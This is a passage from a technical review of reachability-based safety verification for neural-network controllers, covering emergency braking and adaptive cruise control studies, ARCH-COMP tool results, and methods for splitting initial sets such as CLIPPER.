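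The approximate star scheme meets this condition. If one initial set lies inside another, it stays inside at every step, because both the exact computation and enclosing each result in its smallest box preserve containment. The smaller set's largest inverse TTC is therefore no higher, and neither is its largest speed, so its threshold is no stricter. Algorithm 2 then proves for the smaller set whatever it proves for the larger one. Verifiers that use a rule of thumb to choose between several approximations can violate the condition, because the rule may choose a worse approximation for the smaller set.

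With whole-number speeds up to the full-braking limits, bisection would need at most 49 runs for all nine bands instead of 143. The advantage grows as δ shrinks:

| δ (m/s) | Runs with small steps | Runs with bisection, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1,349 | 79 |

Bisection may reduce computing time by less than it reduces the number of runs, because it tests some wide sets early on. Checking each reachable set as soon as it is computed, instead of computing all 50 first, would end many failing runs sooner.

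Another improvement is to verify only the added slice of speeds. Once speeds up to 25 metres per second are proved safe, a proof for speeds between 25 and 26 is enough to extend the region, and a narrow slice usually gives tighter reachable sets. But the slices are not nested, so an uncertain result for one slice implies nothing about the next, and bisection does not apply. The same idea works in several dimensions by splitting the initial set into boxes.

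For a monotone verifier, the ±δ error that Tran and colleagues give is one-sided. The proof starts to fail somewhere between the last bound that passed and the next one, so the recorded speed is at most δ below that point. A smaller δ locates the point more precisely but does not move it closer to the controller's true limit.

### What fifty steps can establish

Fifty steps are 3.3 seconds, and a car can do little wrong in that time if it starts slowly enough. The last column of the results table measures how much of the region comes from this alone. A coasting car is in its most dangerous position at the end of the horizon, when it has travelled 10v/3 metres. It meets the requirement throughout if

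d − 10v/3 > v²/12.5.

From 30 metres, the car would stay safe without braking at speeds up to 7.6 metres per second, and the search verified 8. From 40 metres, the no-brakes limit is 9.7, and the search verified 10. The verified speeds in these two bands are therefore only slightly higher than they would be without brakes. The proof is more informative about the network at longer distances, where the verified speed exceeds the no-brakes limit by up to 7.3 metres per second.

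The 50-step horizon is an even weaker test of whether the car avoids an actual collision. At the verified top speed, a car with no brakes would cover 86.7 metres in 50 steps, not enough to reach an obstacle 90 metres away. At the top speeds verified for the bands that start at 50, 70 and 80 metres, it would reach the obstacle exactly at the end of the horizon. The strength of the study's safety result therefore comes mostly from the time-to-collision requirement, since proving only that the car avoids contact for 50 steps would have shown very little.

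The sample run also shows that a car can start in the verified region and later leave it. The car started inside the region and came within 2 metres of the obstacle in 8.53 seconds. If it had stayed at or below the verified speed in every band, it would have needed at least 8.55 seconds just to come within 10 metres, so it must have exceeded the verified speed at some point.

This is not a contradiction, because the proof for the starting state covers only the next 50 steps, and a state the car passes through may have no proof for the 50 steps that follow it. But it prevents anyone from chaining the proofs, using a new one each time the old one runs out. Chaining would work if every car that started in the region were back inside it when its proof ran out. This condition is close to the idea of an invariant set and leads to proofs without a time limit.

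The 50-step result is more useful if the car has a separate emergency brake. Any state that meets the requirement leaves enough room for a full stop, apart from a small allowance for the length of a control step. So for the first 3.3 seconds after the network takes over, a backup system could still stop the car in time. Determining whether the network would stop the car without the backup requires analyzing a longer horizon.

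### Whether the search found the entire region

Tran and colleagues claim in their abstract to have determined "the entire region of the initial conditions" for which safety is guaranteed. Read literally, the claim covers only the states their method can guarantee safe for 50 steps, using bands of 10 metres. States above the staircase may still be safe. The paper reports no failing run of the braking system from any of them, and the sample run passed through some of them before stopping safely.

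The verified region also covers only a little over a third of the initial speeds used in training, which ran from 25 to 27.8 metres per second. Above the verified maximum of 26, the study reports good performance in simulation but no proof of safety. A narrower range of starting distances close to 100 metres might have passed at higher speeds, because the search also had to cover cars starting at 90 metres.

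The lowest speed that each proof covers is also unclear. The search raises only the upper speed bound, so the lower bound stays where the search began. The paper gives neither that lower bound nor the value of δ. All nine results are whole numbers, which would fit a δ of 1 metre per second but could also come from rounding. Readers can check both values in the scripts behind the published results, which Tran and colleagues released with the *NNV* toolbox under the tag emsoft2019. *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification* advises anyone reproducing a tagged publication to download that version. The current VeriVITAL tutorial can't replace those scripts, because its braking example sets up a single verification over 50 steps and no speed search.

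The lower bound matters because a learned controller is not necessarily safer at lower speeds. The network never started a training episode at 95 metres and 20 metres per second, so its training gives little reason to trust it there. As long as the model never turns a braking command into forward acceleration, any braking is at least as good as none. In the 90–100 metre band, every speed up to the no-brakes limit of 18.7 metres per second therefore meets the requirement for 50 steps whatever the network does, and no verification is needed. Between 18.7 and 26 metres per second, the guarantee depends on the range of speeds that Tran and colleagues tested.

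## Adaptive cruise control: uncertain results and nonlinear vehicle models

The braking study has one moving car and a linear plant. In a second experiment in the same paper, Tran and colleagues verified a cruise controller with two moving cars and air drag, which makes the plant nonlinear. Several runs gave an uncertain result, so they also searched for failures by simulation.

### The scenario

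Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver has set and slows it when the car ahead is too close. In the experiment, the following car travels at about its set speed of 30 metres per second. The lead car, 79 to 100 metres ahead, is slightly faster until its driver suddenly brakes. For the next 5 seconds the distance between the cars must satisfy

x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_ego,

where "ego" marks the following car. The required gap is 10 metres plus the distance this car covers in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. A car that violates the requirement is following too closely but may be nowhere near a collision.

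Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration γ, which change according to

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = γ,  dγ/dt = −2γ + 2a − μv².

Here a is the commanded acceleration, and the actual acceleration follows it with a lag of about half a second. The drag term μv², with μ = 0.0001, is the only nonlinear part. The lead car's commanded acceleration is −2 metres per second squared, and the network sets the following car's every 0.1 seconds.

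The lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The following car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and at a position of 10 to 11 metres. Both cars start with zero acceleration. The search varies the lead car's initial position, and smaller values are more dangerous because they put the cars closer together.

These networks were trained to imitate model predictive control, not by reinforcement learning. Model predictive control is a conventional method that uses a model of the plant to plan a short way ahead, applies the first action of the plan and then plans again. A network that reproduces its decisions takes much less computation to run. The same verification algorithm would also apply to a network trained by reinforcement learning, because its only inputs are the finished weights, the plant equations and the initial set.

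### Ten starting ranges and four networks

Tran and colleagues divided the lead vehicle's positions, from 90 to 110 metres, into ten 2-metre ranges and verified each range separately for four networks, all with 20 neurons per hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Verified lead positions (m) | Uncertain (m) | Time for all ten ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92–110 | 90–92 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 90–110 | none | 51 minutes |
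| 7 | 96–110 | 90–96 | 80 minutes |
| 10 | 100–110 | 90–100 | 7.7 hours |

They called the five-layer network the safest of the four and concluded that larger controllers are not necessarily good candidates for keeping the system safe. But the verdicts do not support ranking the controllers by safety, because a simple calculation suggests that the analysis, not the controllers, caused the uncertain verdicts.

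Suppose the following car ignores the lead car and holds its speed. Drag can be left out because it slows both cars by nearly the same amount. In 5 seconds, the braking lead car falls 20.5 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. In the worst case, the lead car starts at its slowest and the following car starts at its fastest and farthest forward. The final gap is then x_lead − 22.5 metres, where x_lead is the lead car's starting position. The required gap at 30.2 metres per second is 52.3 metres. The following car therefore meets the requirement without reacting if the lead car starts beyond 74.8 metres, and all ten ranges of starting positions lie at least 15 metres beyond that.

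To violate the requirement from 90 metres, a controller would have to accelerate while the lead car brakes. A constant acceleration command would have to be at least 0.9 metres per second squared, which would take the car above 34 metres per second even though its set speed is 30. A badly trained network could do this, but simulation found no such case, so the uncertain verdicts for the larger networks are much more likely to come from loose reachable sets than from dangerous driving. For the same reason, the safe verdicts prove little more than that the networks do not accelerate sharply behind a braking car.

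### Simulation after an uncertain verdict

Tran and colleagues followed up the uncertain results with random simulations. They found violations for all four networks at lead positions between 65 and 70 metres, but none between 70 and 110 metres.

Proofs and simulated failures together bound the critical initial condition from both sides. This boundary is the largest lead position, up to 110 metres, from which at least one initial state leads to a violation. For the five-layer network, it lies between 65 and 90 metres, because simulation found a failure beyond 65 metres and the proofs establish safety from 90 metres up. For the ten-layer network, it lies between 65 and 100 metres. The speed search for the emergency brake had proofs but no simulated failures.

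Between 70 and 90 metres, the five-layer network has not been proved safe, but no failure is known. Random simulation is weak evidence of safety there because the dangerous states are in one corner of the initial set. If a tester draws the two positions and two speeds independently and uniformly, only one run in 10,000 has all four in the worst tenth of their ranges. Starting a few runs at the corner would be a harder test.

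The failures between 65 and 70 metres are avoidable. Even from the worst corner at 65 metres, a constant braking command of 0.7 metres per second squared keeps the required gap for all 5 seconds. Tran and colleagues observed that the networks slowed the car in these runs, so they must have braked too late or too gently.

A simulated failure may also not be real, because numerical simulation rounds numbers and advances in finite time steps. Newer tools check such failures with reachability analysis. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the toolbox CORA does this. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA computes an enclosure guaranteed to contain the true run. If every state in the enclosure is unsafe at some moment, the run must be unsafe, even if the enclosure is loose. CORA tries to prove safety only when the simulations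 find no violation, which avoids wasting time on a proof that cannot succeed.

Another tool, JuliaReach, picks an initial point and encloses the run from there in the same way. For a model aircraft whose controller breaks its limits, it started from the highest value of every variable, which is a corner of the initial set, and proved a violation within seven control periods. The same choice proved a violation for a double pendulum within eighteen periods. Corners are a natural first guess, but the worst state is not guaranteed to be at one.

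The same reasoning applies to a set of starting points. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report that *NNV*, the toolbox used in the braking study, refuted the aircraft's requirement by computing reachable sets from a smaller initial region. If the whole enclosure computed from such a region enters the unsafe states, every initial state in the region leads to failure, so reachability analysis can remove the entire region from the map instead of a single point.

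### A controller that failed on a second model

In *NNV* (2020), Tran and colleagues made the scenario harder. The lead car brakes at 5 metres per second squared instead of 2 and starts only 59 to 62 metres ahead. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. They varied the lead car's initial speed and verified the controller on both a nonlinear vehicle model with drag and the linear model without drag that they had used to train it.

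Doing nothing no longer meets the requirement. The second column of the table gives the smallest constant braking command that does so from the worst corner of each range, also calculated from the linear equations.

| Lead car's initial speed (m/s) | Braking needed (m/s²) | Linear plant | Nonlinear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | 3.2 | safe | unsafe |
| 28–29 | 3.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 27–28 | 3.8 | safe | unsafe |
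| 26–27 | 4.1 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 25–26 | 4.4 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 24–25 | 4.7 | unsafe | unsafe |

With the over-approximate method, if the reachable set touches the unsafe states, *NNV* runs 1,000 random simulations. It reports "unsafe" if at least one simulation reaches an unsafe state and "unknown" otherwise, so a simulated failure confirms each of the nine unsafe verdicts.

For the linear plant, the exact star method can also return every initial state that leads to a violation. The required gap is a linear condition on the state, so its violation at a given step adds one linear constraint on the star's weights. The weights that satisfy this constraint give the initial states that lead to that violation. Repeating this for every step and star divides the whole initial set into safe and unsafe parts, which a search that stops at the first uncertain result cannot do.

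Tran and colleagues were surprised by the nonlinear results and attributed them to the small friction term. They warned that controllers trained on simulation data may not work in real systems, because the simulated plant never matches the real one. The warning is sound, but friction of this size does not explain the result well. For the same commands, friction slows the following car slightly more than the lead car, because the following car is faster. In the 29–30 range, this changes the outcome by about a quarter of a metre in the following car's favour. Friction could cause a violation only if the network reacted strongly to speed differences of about 0.1 metres per second. Otherwise, the two experiments must have differed in some other way. A nonlinear plant alone does not make such a network fail, since the five-layer network of 2019 passed all ten ranges with the same friction term,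 though in a much easier scenario.

Whatever caused them, the three reversed verdicts illustrate that a safety proof holds only for the equations it uses. A model with an uncertain input, the kind that Althoff and colleagues recommend, can cover both the linear and nonlinear models. For speeds between 0 and 31 metres per second, μv² never exceeds 0.1. If the linear model had an extra term that could take any value between −0.1 and 0 at any moment, it would include every behaviour of the nonlinear model in that speed range. A safety proof for this wider model would then also hold with drag, but the reachable set would be larger.

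### Enclosing a nonlinear plant

Between network updates, the command stays fixed and the plant follows its differential equations. A nonlinear plant turns a flat-sided set of states into a curved one, so the verifier needs an enclosure, which is a set that contains every state the plant could reach. Current tools combine techniques for the plant with techniques for the network, and each technique introduces its own error.

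**Zonotopes with linearisation.** A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints are that each weight αᵢ lies between −1 and 1. In 2019 Tran and colleagues used the zonotope method in CORA, which divides the time between control updates into smaller steps. In each step, it approximates the equations linearly around a point and adds a bound on the approximation error. The set from the last step is the network's next input and the starting set for the next control period.

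The drag term shows where the error comes from. Around a speed w,

v² = w² + 2w(v − w) + (v − w)².

The linear approximation omits the last term, which grows with the square of the distance from w. For speeds between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, with w in the middle, the omitted term is at most 0.01. Multiplied by μ, it adds only one millionth to the equation, while the lead car's braking contributes −4. Even for a set 10 metres per second wide, the error is only 0.0025. The plant's curvature is therefore very unlikely to have caused the uncertain results of 2019, and most of the over-approximation probably arose where the analysis joined the network to the plant. The linearisation error matters much more in systems with strong curvature, such as a pendulum swinging through a large angle. Zonotopes also accumulate basis vectors over successive steps, and replacing many small ones with a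 few larger ones to save time makes the set bigger.

**Taylor models.** A Taylor model writes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval for everything the polynomial omits:

x(t) ∈ p(x₀, t) + I.

The polynomial preserves the relations between variables, much as shared weights do in a star set. Terms above the chosen degree go into the interval I, and later steps treat them as unrelated to the rest of the state. A higher degree reduces this loss but takes more time. JuliaReach solves the cruise-control problem with polynomials of degree 5 in time and only degree 1 in the initial state, which suits this nearly linear plant. It uses zonotopes for the network, so it must convert between the two representations at each control update, which can add further error.

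**Polynomial zonotopes** allow products and powers of the weights. For example, a polynomial zonotope can represent the curve (α, α²) for −1 ≤ α ≤ 1 exactly by multiplying the basis vector (1, 0) by α and (0, 1) by α². Ordinary zonotopes and single star sets are convex, so if they contain the curve, they must also contain the area between it and the straight line joining its ends. CORA now uses polynomial zonotopes for networks and plants. A ReLU is not a polynomial, so the method approximates it with one and adds an error term. The number of terms grows with every layer and time step, and reducing that number enlarges the set.

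CROWN, a linear bound propagation method for neural networks, encloses each activation function between two straight lines and combines the lines through all the layers. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the network's output, each a linear function of its input. Because the bounds depend on the state, they preserve part of the link between the state and the control input.

The earlier made-up system, x_next = x − ReLU(0.5x) with x in [−1, 1], shows how much the choice of lines matters. Write y for the ReLU's input, 0.5x. The line λy lies on or below the ReLU for any λ between 0 and 1, and each choice gives a valid upper limit for the next state:

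| λ | Lower bound on the control input | Upper limit of next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25x | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5x | 0.5 (exact) |

A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of λ. In a network with many neurons, no choice is best everywhere, and the remaining gaps add up. If a neuron's input ranges from l < 0 to r > 0, the upper line is −rl/(r − l) too high at zero, so this error grows linearly with the width of the range, not quadratically. CROWN-Reach inserts CROWN's linear bounds into Taylor models of the plant, which preserves the relation between state and control input.

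The tool immrax, which joined the annual competition in 2025, builds a larger system whose variables describe the boundaries of the reachable set. Simulating a single trajectory of this larger system gives an enclosure for all runs of the original one. The first algorithm in immrax uses intervals, and a newer one moves a set with flat sides along a central trajectory, using CROWN for the network and a linearisation for the plant. This set can turn and stretch with the motion, whereas the interval method's axis-aligned box has to grow to contain a tilted set.

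### Cruise control in the annual competition

ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition between verification tools, and 2026 was the eighth year of its category for neural network controllers. The category uses the nonlinear cruise-control model from 2019 and a controller with five layers of 20 neurons each. The tools now verify all lead positions from 90 to 110 metres as one initial set, so they no longer need ten ranges. Every tool that took part in 2025 or 2026 succeeded.

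| Tool | 2025 (s) | 2026 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| CORA | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| *NNV* | 26.8 | did not take part |
| immrax (different control loop) | 0.07 | 0.12 |

In 2019 the five-layer network took 51 minutes on a four-core PC. The competition server has a 64-core processor, so part of the gain comes from hardware. The times hardly changed between the two competitions, which used the same server. Sasaki and colleagues report larger gains for JuliaReach on other problems after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, with one double-pendulum proof going from 40 minutes to 14.

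Every tool solves this problem within half a minute, so it no longer shows much about their limits, especially since a car that holds its speed would also pass. It could be more useful as a search problem. The competition fixes the initial set, so none of these results shows how far below 90 metres a proof is possible. Eight runs of bisection would locate, to within 0.1 metres, the point between 65 and 90 metres where the proof fails. At 3 seconds per run, this would take less than half a minute, if runs near the boundary were no slower and the verifier were monotone.

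### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Only two of the competition's twelve problem descriptions mention reinforcement learning, those for spacecraft docking and robot navigation. Most of the others describe a controller that imitates an existing one.

The docking controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and steers one spacecraft towards another. For 40 seconds, the craft's speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second plus a small multiple of its distance from the target. No tool has proved that the controller meets this requirement for the full initial set. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear requirement, the only one in the competition.

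Another likely reason is that the initial set comes very close to the speed limit. At its nearest and fastest corner, the craft is 99 metres away and moving at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. An enclosure that overstates the speed at that corner by 0.01 metres per second fails at the start, even if the controller slows the craft immediately. JuliaReach did find a proof after halving the range of initial velocities in both directions, which moves the corner well away from the limit but leaves a quarter of the original four-dimensional volume.

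In the navigation problem, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal within 6 seconds. The competition includes two controllers of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with a variant that uses sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the standard controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. Both controllers have the same task and initial set, so the training method largely determined how difficult the proof was here.

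### Same benchmark, different problem

The tool immrax assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, whereas in the official problems the network updates the command at fixed intervals and holds it in between. A "verified" result from immrax therefore doesn't prove the same thing as a "verified" result on the official problem, and its cruise-control time is not directly comparable with the other tools' times.

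The change can also reverse a verification result. The other tools verify that a single pendulum is within a given range of angles from 0.5 seconds onwards, but with continuous feedback, a run from one corner of the initial set reaches that range too late. For a problem about turning a rigid body, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table and discussion, but as verified in their description of the run. The 2026 report repeats the contradiction between table and description.

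In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The controller should be safe for all of them. Tools that cannot follow every choice may select one per step, either the middle value or the worst case, which brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the controller with the middle value but found a collision risk with the worst case. JuliaReach used only the middle value, so its proof for this climb rate does not establish safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose.

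JuliaReach also simplified a driving problem by treating a disturbance as an unknown constant. Its proof therefore covers every constant value in the permitted range, but not a disturbance that varies during the run.

Some tools verified only part of the initial set. CORA's table lists the problem of balancing a pole on a cart as verified, with an asterisk because the proof covers only 40 per cent of the original range in each of four variables, or less than 3 per cent of the volume. For a twelve-variable quadrotor, JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after shrinking the ranges of the six uncertain variables to a hundredth of their width, or one trillionth of the volume. CORA verified the full quadrotor set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also verified the full set, but it had to divide the set into 1,024 smaller ones and took almost an hour.

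## Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes

CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor only after dividing its initial set into 1,024 boxes. A verified region is the union of all sets proved safe, so it can have steps, holes or separate pieces. The search for the highest safe speed, by contrast, produced a single rectangle per distance band.

### Why smaller boxes give tighter results

The made-up system x′ = x − ReLU(0.5x) shows the effect. For x in [−1, 1], a method that treats the state and the control input as independent ranges gives [−1.5, 1] instead of the true [−1, 0.5]. If it first cuts the initial set at zero, the control input is zero throughout [−1, 0], and the result for that half is exact. For the other half it computes [−0.5, 1], and further cuts bring the upper limit down:

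| Equal parts of [0, 1] | Upper limit after one step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 0.5625 |
| True value | 0.5 |

Each halving of the boxes removes half of the remaining error. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, proved a general version for interval methods. If the input box has width w, the computed output range of a network with L layers is too wide by at most

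γ·w,  with γ = ξᴸ·‖W₁‖·…·‖W_L‖.

Here ξ is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for a ReLU, and ‖Wᵢ‖ measures how much layer i can stretch its input. With three ReLU layers that each stretch by up to 4, γ is 64, so an input box 0.1 wide allows an excess of up to 6.4. Training fixes γ, so the analyst can reduce this excess only by making the box narrower.

Some errors shrink faster than the box. Fewer neurons change sign within a smaller box, and for a smooth plant, halving the box's width typically quarters the linearisation error. These gains also grow over time, because smaller errors compound less. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) call this compounding the wrapping effect in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*.

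### How the number of boxes grows

A grid with ten intervals per variable has 10ⁿ boxes for n variables. The times below assume half a second per box, which is fast for a complete verification run.

| Variables split | Boxes | Time, one box after another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 83 minutes |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 5.8 days |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 16,000 years |

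A graphics processor can work on many boxes at once. If it handled a thousand in the time it takes to handle one, the six-variable grid would take about 8 minutes, but the twelve-variable grid would still take 16 years. Fewer boxes are needed in practice because only variables with uncertain starting values have to be split. The cruise-control problem has four such variables out of six, and the quadrotor has six out of twelve. CROWN-Reach's 1,024 boxes amount to only about three intervals for each of the quadrotor's six.

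Many of the boxes in a uniform grid are unnecessary. Suppose the made-up system has to be below 0.6 after one step. To prove this, equal boxes must be an eighth wide, so covering [−1, 1] takes 16. An adaptive method, which halves only the boxes that fail, needs five: [−1, 0], [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75], [0.75, 0.875] and [0.875, 1]. If the limit is 0.501 instead, the uniform grid needs 1,024 boxes and the adaptive method needs 11.

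The saving is this large because only the states near x = 1 come close to the limit. When states all over the initial set come close to it, the adaptive method has to split nearly every box and ends up with roughly the full grid.

### Earlier rules for choosing the cuts

Xiang and colleagues used simulation to decide which boxes to split. Their algorithm runs the network on sample inputs and draws a box around the outputs. It then computes an output range for the whole input box. If the computed range extends beyond the simulated one, the algorithm bisects the input box and repeats the check on each half, until the pieces reach a minimum width. A box whose computed range lies inside the simulated range needs no further splitting, because a tighter result for it would not change the overall range. The simulations only affect which boxes are split, so a poor sample can slow the algorithm but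 can't make the result unsound.

They tested this on a network that predicts a robot arm's position from its two joint angles. A uniform grid needed 16,384 boxes and took 4.4 seconds. The simulation-guided version reached the same output range with 397 boxes in 0.14 seconds. In this test the boxes divide the inputs of a standalone network, but the paper also uses the method in a reachability algorithm for the closed loop.

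In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) present Reach-LP, which splits the set of initial states into equal boxes. It combines CROWN's linear bounds with a linear plant and uses linear programming to find the extremes of each next state. They compared it with Reach-SDP, an earlier method that uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that takes more computation. The test system was a double integrator, which has a position, a velocity and a controlled acceleration, and its controller had two hidden layers of five neurons each.

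| Method | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 boxes | 347.14 | 19.35 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-LP, 16 boxes | 9.87 | 19.87 |

The error compares the area of the computed set with that of the smallest box around simulated states, and is zero when the areas are equal. With 16 boxes, Reach-LP was about ten times as tight as unsplit Reach-SDP and took half the time. (One figure caption in the paper swaps these two factors.) When both methods used splitting, their errors were nearly equal, but Reach-LP took a thirty-fifth of the time, so using a fast method on many boxes was worthwhile on this problem.

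Splitting the initial set also let Reach-LP prove a property it could not prove for the whole set. With 16 boxes, it proved that the system reaches a goal region after five steps and avoids a set of unsafe positions on the way.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) extended simulation guidance to the initial states of the closed loop in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, a longer version of the work. Their algorithm repeatedly bisects the box whose reachable set extends farthest beyond the simulated states, unless that set lies within the simulated range at every time step. They recommend splitting mainly for initial sets that are large but have few dimensions.

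Harapanahalli and colleagues also cut boxes partway through a run. At the start of a control period, their algorithm follows each box for a fraction of the period, a tenth in their vehicle example, and extrapolates its width at the end. If the predicted width exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm returns to the start of the period and halves the box along each of its n variables, giving 2ⁿ parts. They use width as the test because, in the error bound they proved, the starting width is multiplied by e^(ct). The growth rate c varies from place to place. Cutting helps most where c is large, and where c is negative the box contracts without being cut.

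Bounding the network usually takes most of the computing time, so the algorithm can reuse a larger box's network bounds for the smaller boxes cut from it. Deep splitting then takes little computing time, but the part of the error that comes from the network bounds doesn't shrink. Cutting every variable at once also requires a lot of computation in high dimensions, because one cut produces 4 boxes in two dimensions, 64 in six and 4,096 in twelve.

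On the double integrator they compared several rules, each at a quick and a slow setting:

| Splitting rule | Quick: time (s) | Quick: area | Slow: time (s) | Slow: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided | 0.079 | 0.10 | 0.833 | 0.0075 |
| Uniform (Reach-LP) | 0.212 | 0.15 | 3.149 | 0.010 |
| Simulation-guided (Reach-LP) | 0.913 | 0.53 | 2.164 | 0.088 |
| Branch-and-bound with Lipschitz bounds | 0.956 | 0.54 | 3.681 | 0.012 |

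At the quick setting, simulation guidance took four times as long as the uniform grid and gave a set more than three times as large. An adaptive rule can therefore do worse than a uniform grid, at least in two dimensions, where grids need little computation. Contraction guidance did best here, but its advantage was smaller on a vehicle with four state variables. One setting took 2.6 seconds, compared with 4.3 for splitting only at the start, but returned a larger set, with a volume of 0.99 against 0.80.

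### Branch-and-bound on the whole loop

None of these rules chooses cuts directly by how much they would help prove the requirement. Akinwande and colleagues designed their algorithm, CLIPPER, around that criterion. It uses branch-and-bound, a standard technique that computes bounds for a problem and splits the problem if the bounds are too loose to settle it.

CLIPPER first writes out the closed loop over several time steps as one large graph, in which copies of the controller and the plant alternate. To bound a nonlinear plant term over a box, it lays a grid of points over the box and computes a lower and an upper value at each point, such that interpolating between them encloses the term. It then places one plane below all the lower values and one above all the upper values. For a chosen slope a, the lower plane is a·x + b, with

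b = min over grid points p of (L(p) − a·p),

where L(p) is the lower value at p. Any slope gives a valid plane, and a gradient search looks for a good one. These planes have the same form as CROWN's bounds on the network, so a single computation can carry linear bounds through plant and controller together and preserve the relations between them across time steps.

The algorithm then runs as follows:

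1. Put the whole input box on a list.
2. Take a box from the list and bound the quantity that the requirement limits.
3. If the bounds satisfy the requirement, the box is proved, so discard it.
4. If they don't, look for a concrete run from the box that breaks the requirement. If there is one, report it and stop.
5. If there is none, cut the box in two and put both parts on the list.
6. When the list is empty, return "verified".

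In step 5, CLIPPER can cut any state variable at any time step, or split on the sign of a neuron. It works backward through the graph to calculate how strongly each candidate affects the final bound, and picks the one with the largest effect. It cuts a state variable at the middle of its range, or at the nearest grid line to the middle if necessary. The two parts may then overlap a little, which takes some extra time, but together they still cover every state.

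The algorithm as written has no other stopping rule. If a safe system only just meets its requirement, the bounds may never become tight enough, and splitting could continue forever. A practical run therefore needs a limit on time or the number of boxes.

By default, CLIPPER advances one time step at a time and uses branch-and-bound to find the lowest and highest value of each state variable. These bounds form a box, which becomes the starting set for the next step. For cruise control, which has six variables and 50 steps, CLIPPER computes 600 bounds. Where the boxes are too loose to meet the requirement, it bounds several steps together.

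### Results on the competition problems

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP suite, converted to discrete time. They report that it solved ten. Four of those have requirements that don't hold in discrete time, so "solved" means only that CLIPPER computed reachable sets. The other eight of the twelve problems call for a proof, and CLIPPER found six. The table gives times in seconds, with a dash where a tool reached no proof or did not support the problem.

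| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 | 111 |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – | – | – |
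| Navigation, robust controller | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – | – | – |

OvertPoly and OVERTVerify are the methods most similar to CLIPPER. They turn the control loop into a mixed-integer program, which uses yes-or-no variables for the signs of the neurons. As a result, they only work on piecewise linear networks and become slow as the network grows. CLIPPER was faster on every problem they support. On the unicycle, it took 79 seconds, while OvertPoly took more than an hour.

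The comparison with CORA is closer. CORA found five of the six proofs and was faster than CLIPPER on three of them. In those three problems the vehicle turns, and the set of possible positions turns with it. CORA's sets can rotate, but CLIPPER stores each reachable set as an axis-aligned box, so it needs extra cuts.

These results come from discrete-time versions of the problems, so they don't rank the tools on the official ones. CORA and CROWN-Reach had each verified the official cruise control and quadrotor problems. In discrete time, CORA took a minute on cruise control instead of about 3 seconds, and it used a coarser setting because its usual one crashed. CROWN-Reach failed after Akinwande and colleagues had modified its source code to remove continuous time. Converting a problem to discrete time can also change the correct answer. The single pendulum meets its official requirement but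 violates it when the plant advances in steps of 0.05 seconds.

A separate test supports cutting at later time steps. With 96 boxes in each case, CLIPPER's final set was 1.4 times smaller for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control than when it could cut only at the start. Allowing later cuts added 25 and 15 per cent to the computing time, respectively. CLIPPER never used its option to split on a neuron in any of the twelve problems. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller could change sign in the first pass, so most of the error came from the plant.

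### Proving one set or mapping its safe part

All the methods so far take one fixed initial set and try to prove it safe or tighten its reachable sets. Finding which part of a larger set is safe is a different task, even if both can split the set in the same way. In step 4 of CLIPPER's algorithm, one failing run ends the search because it shows that the set as a whole doesn't meet the requirement. An algorithm that maps the safe part would instead have to keep splitting the set around the failure, store every box it proves safe, and leave the remaining boxes undecided once they reach a minimum size.

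Cuts at later time steps are also less useful for mapping the safe initial states. Runs from one initial box can pass through several of the later pieces, so proving one piece safe doesn't identify a box of safe initial states. The initial box counts as verified only when every piece is proved safe. The algorithm has to cut the initial box itself to separate its safe part from the rest.

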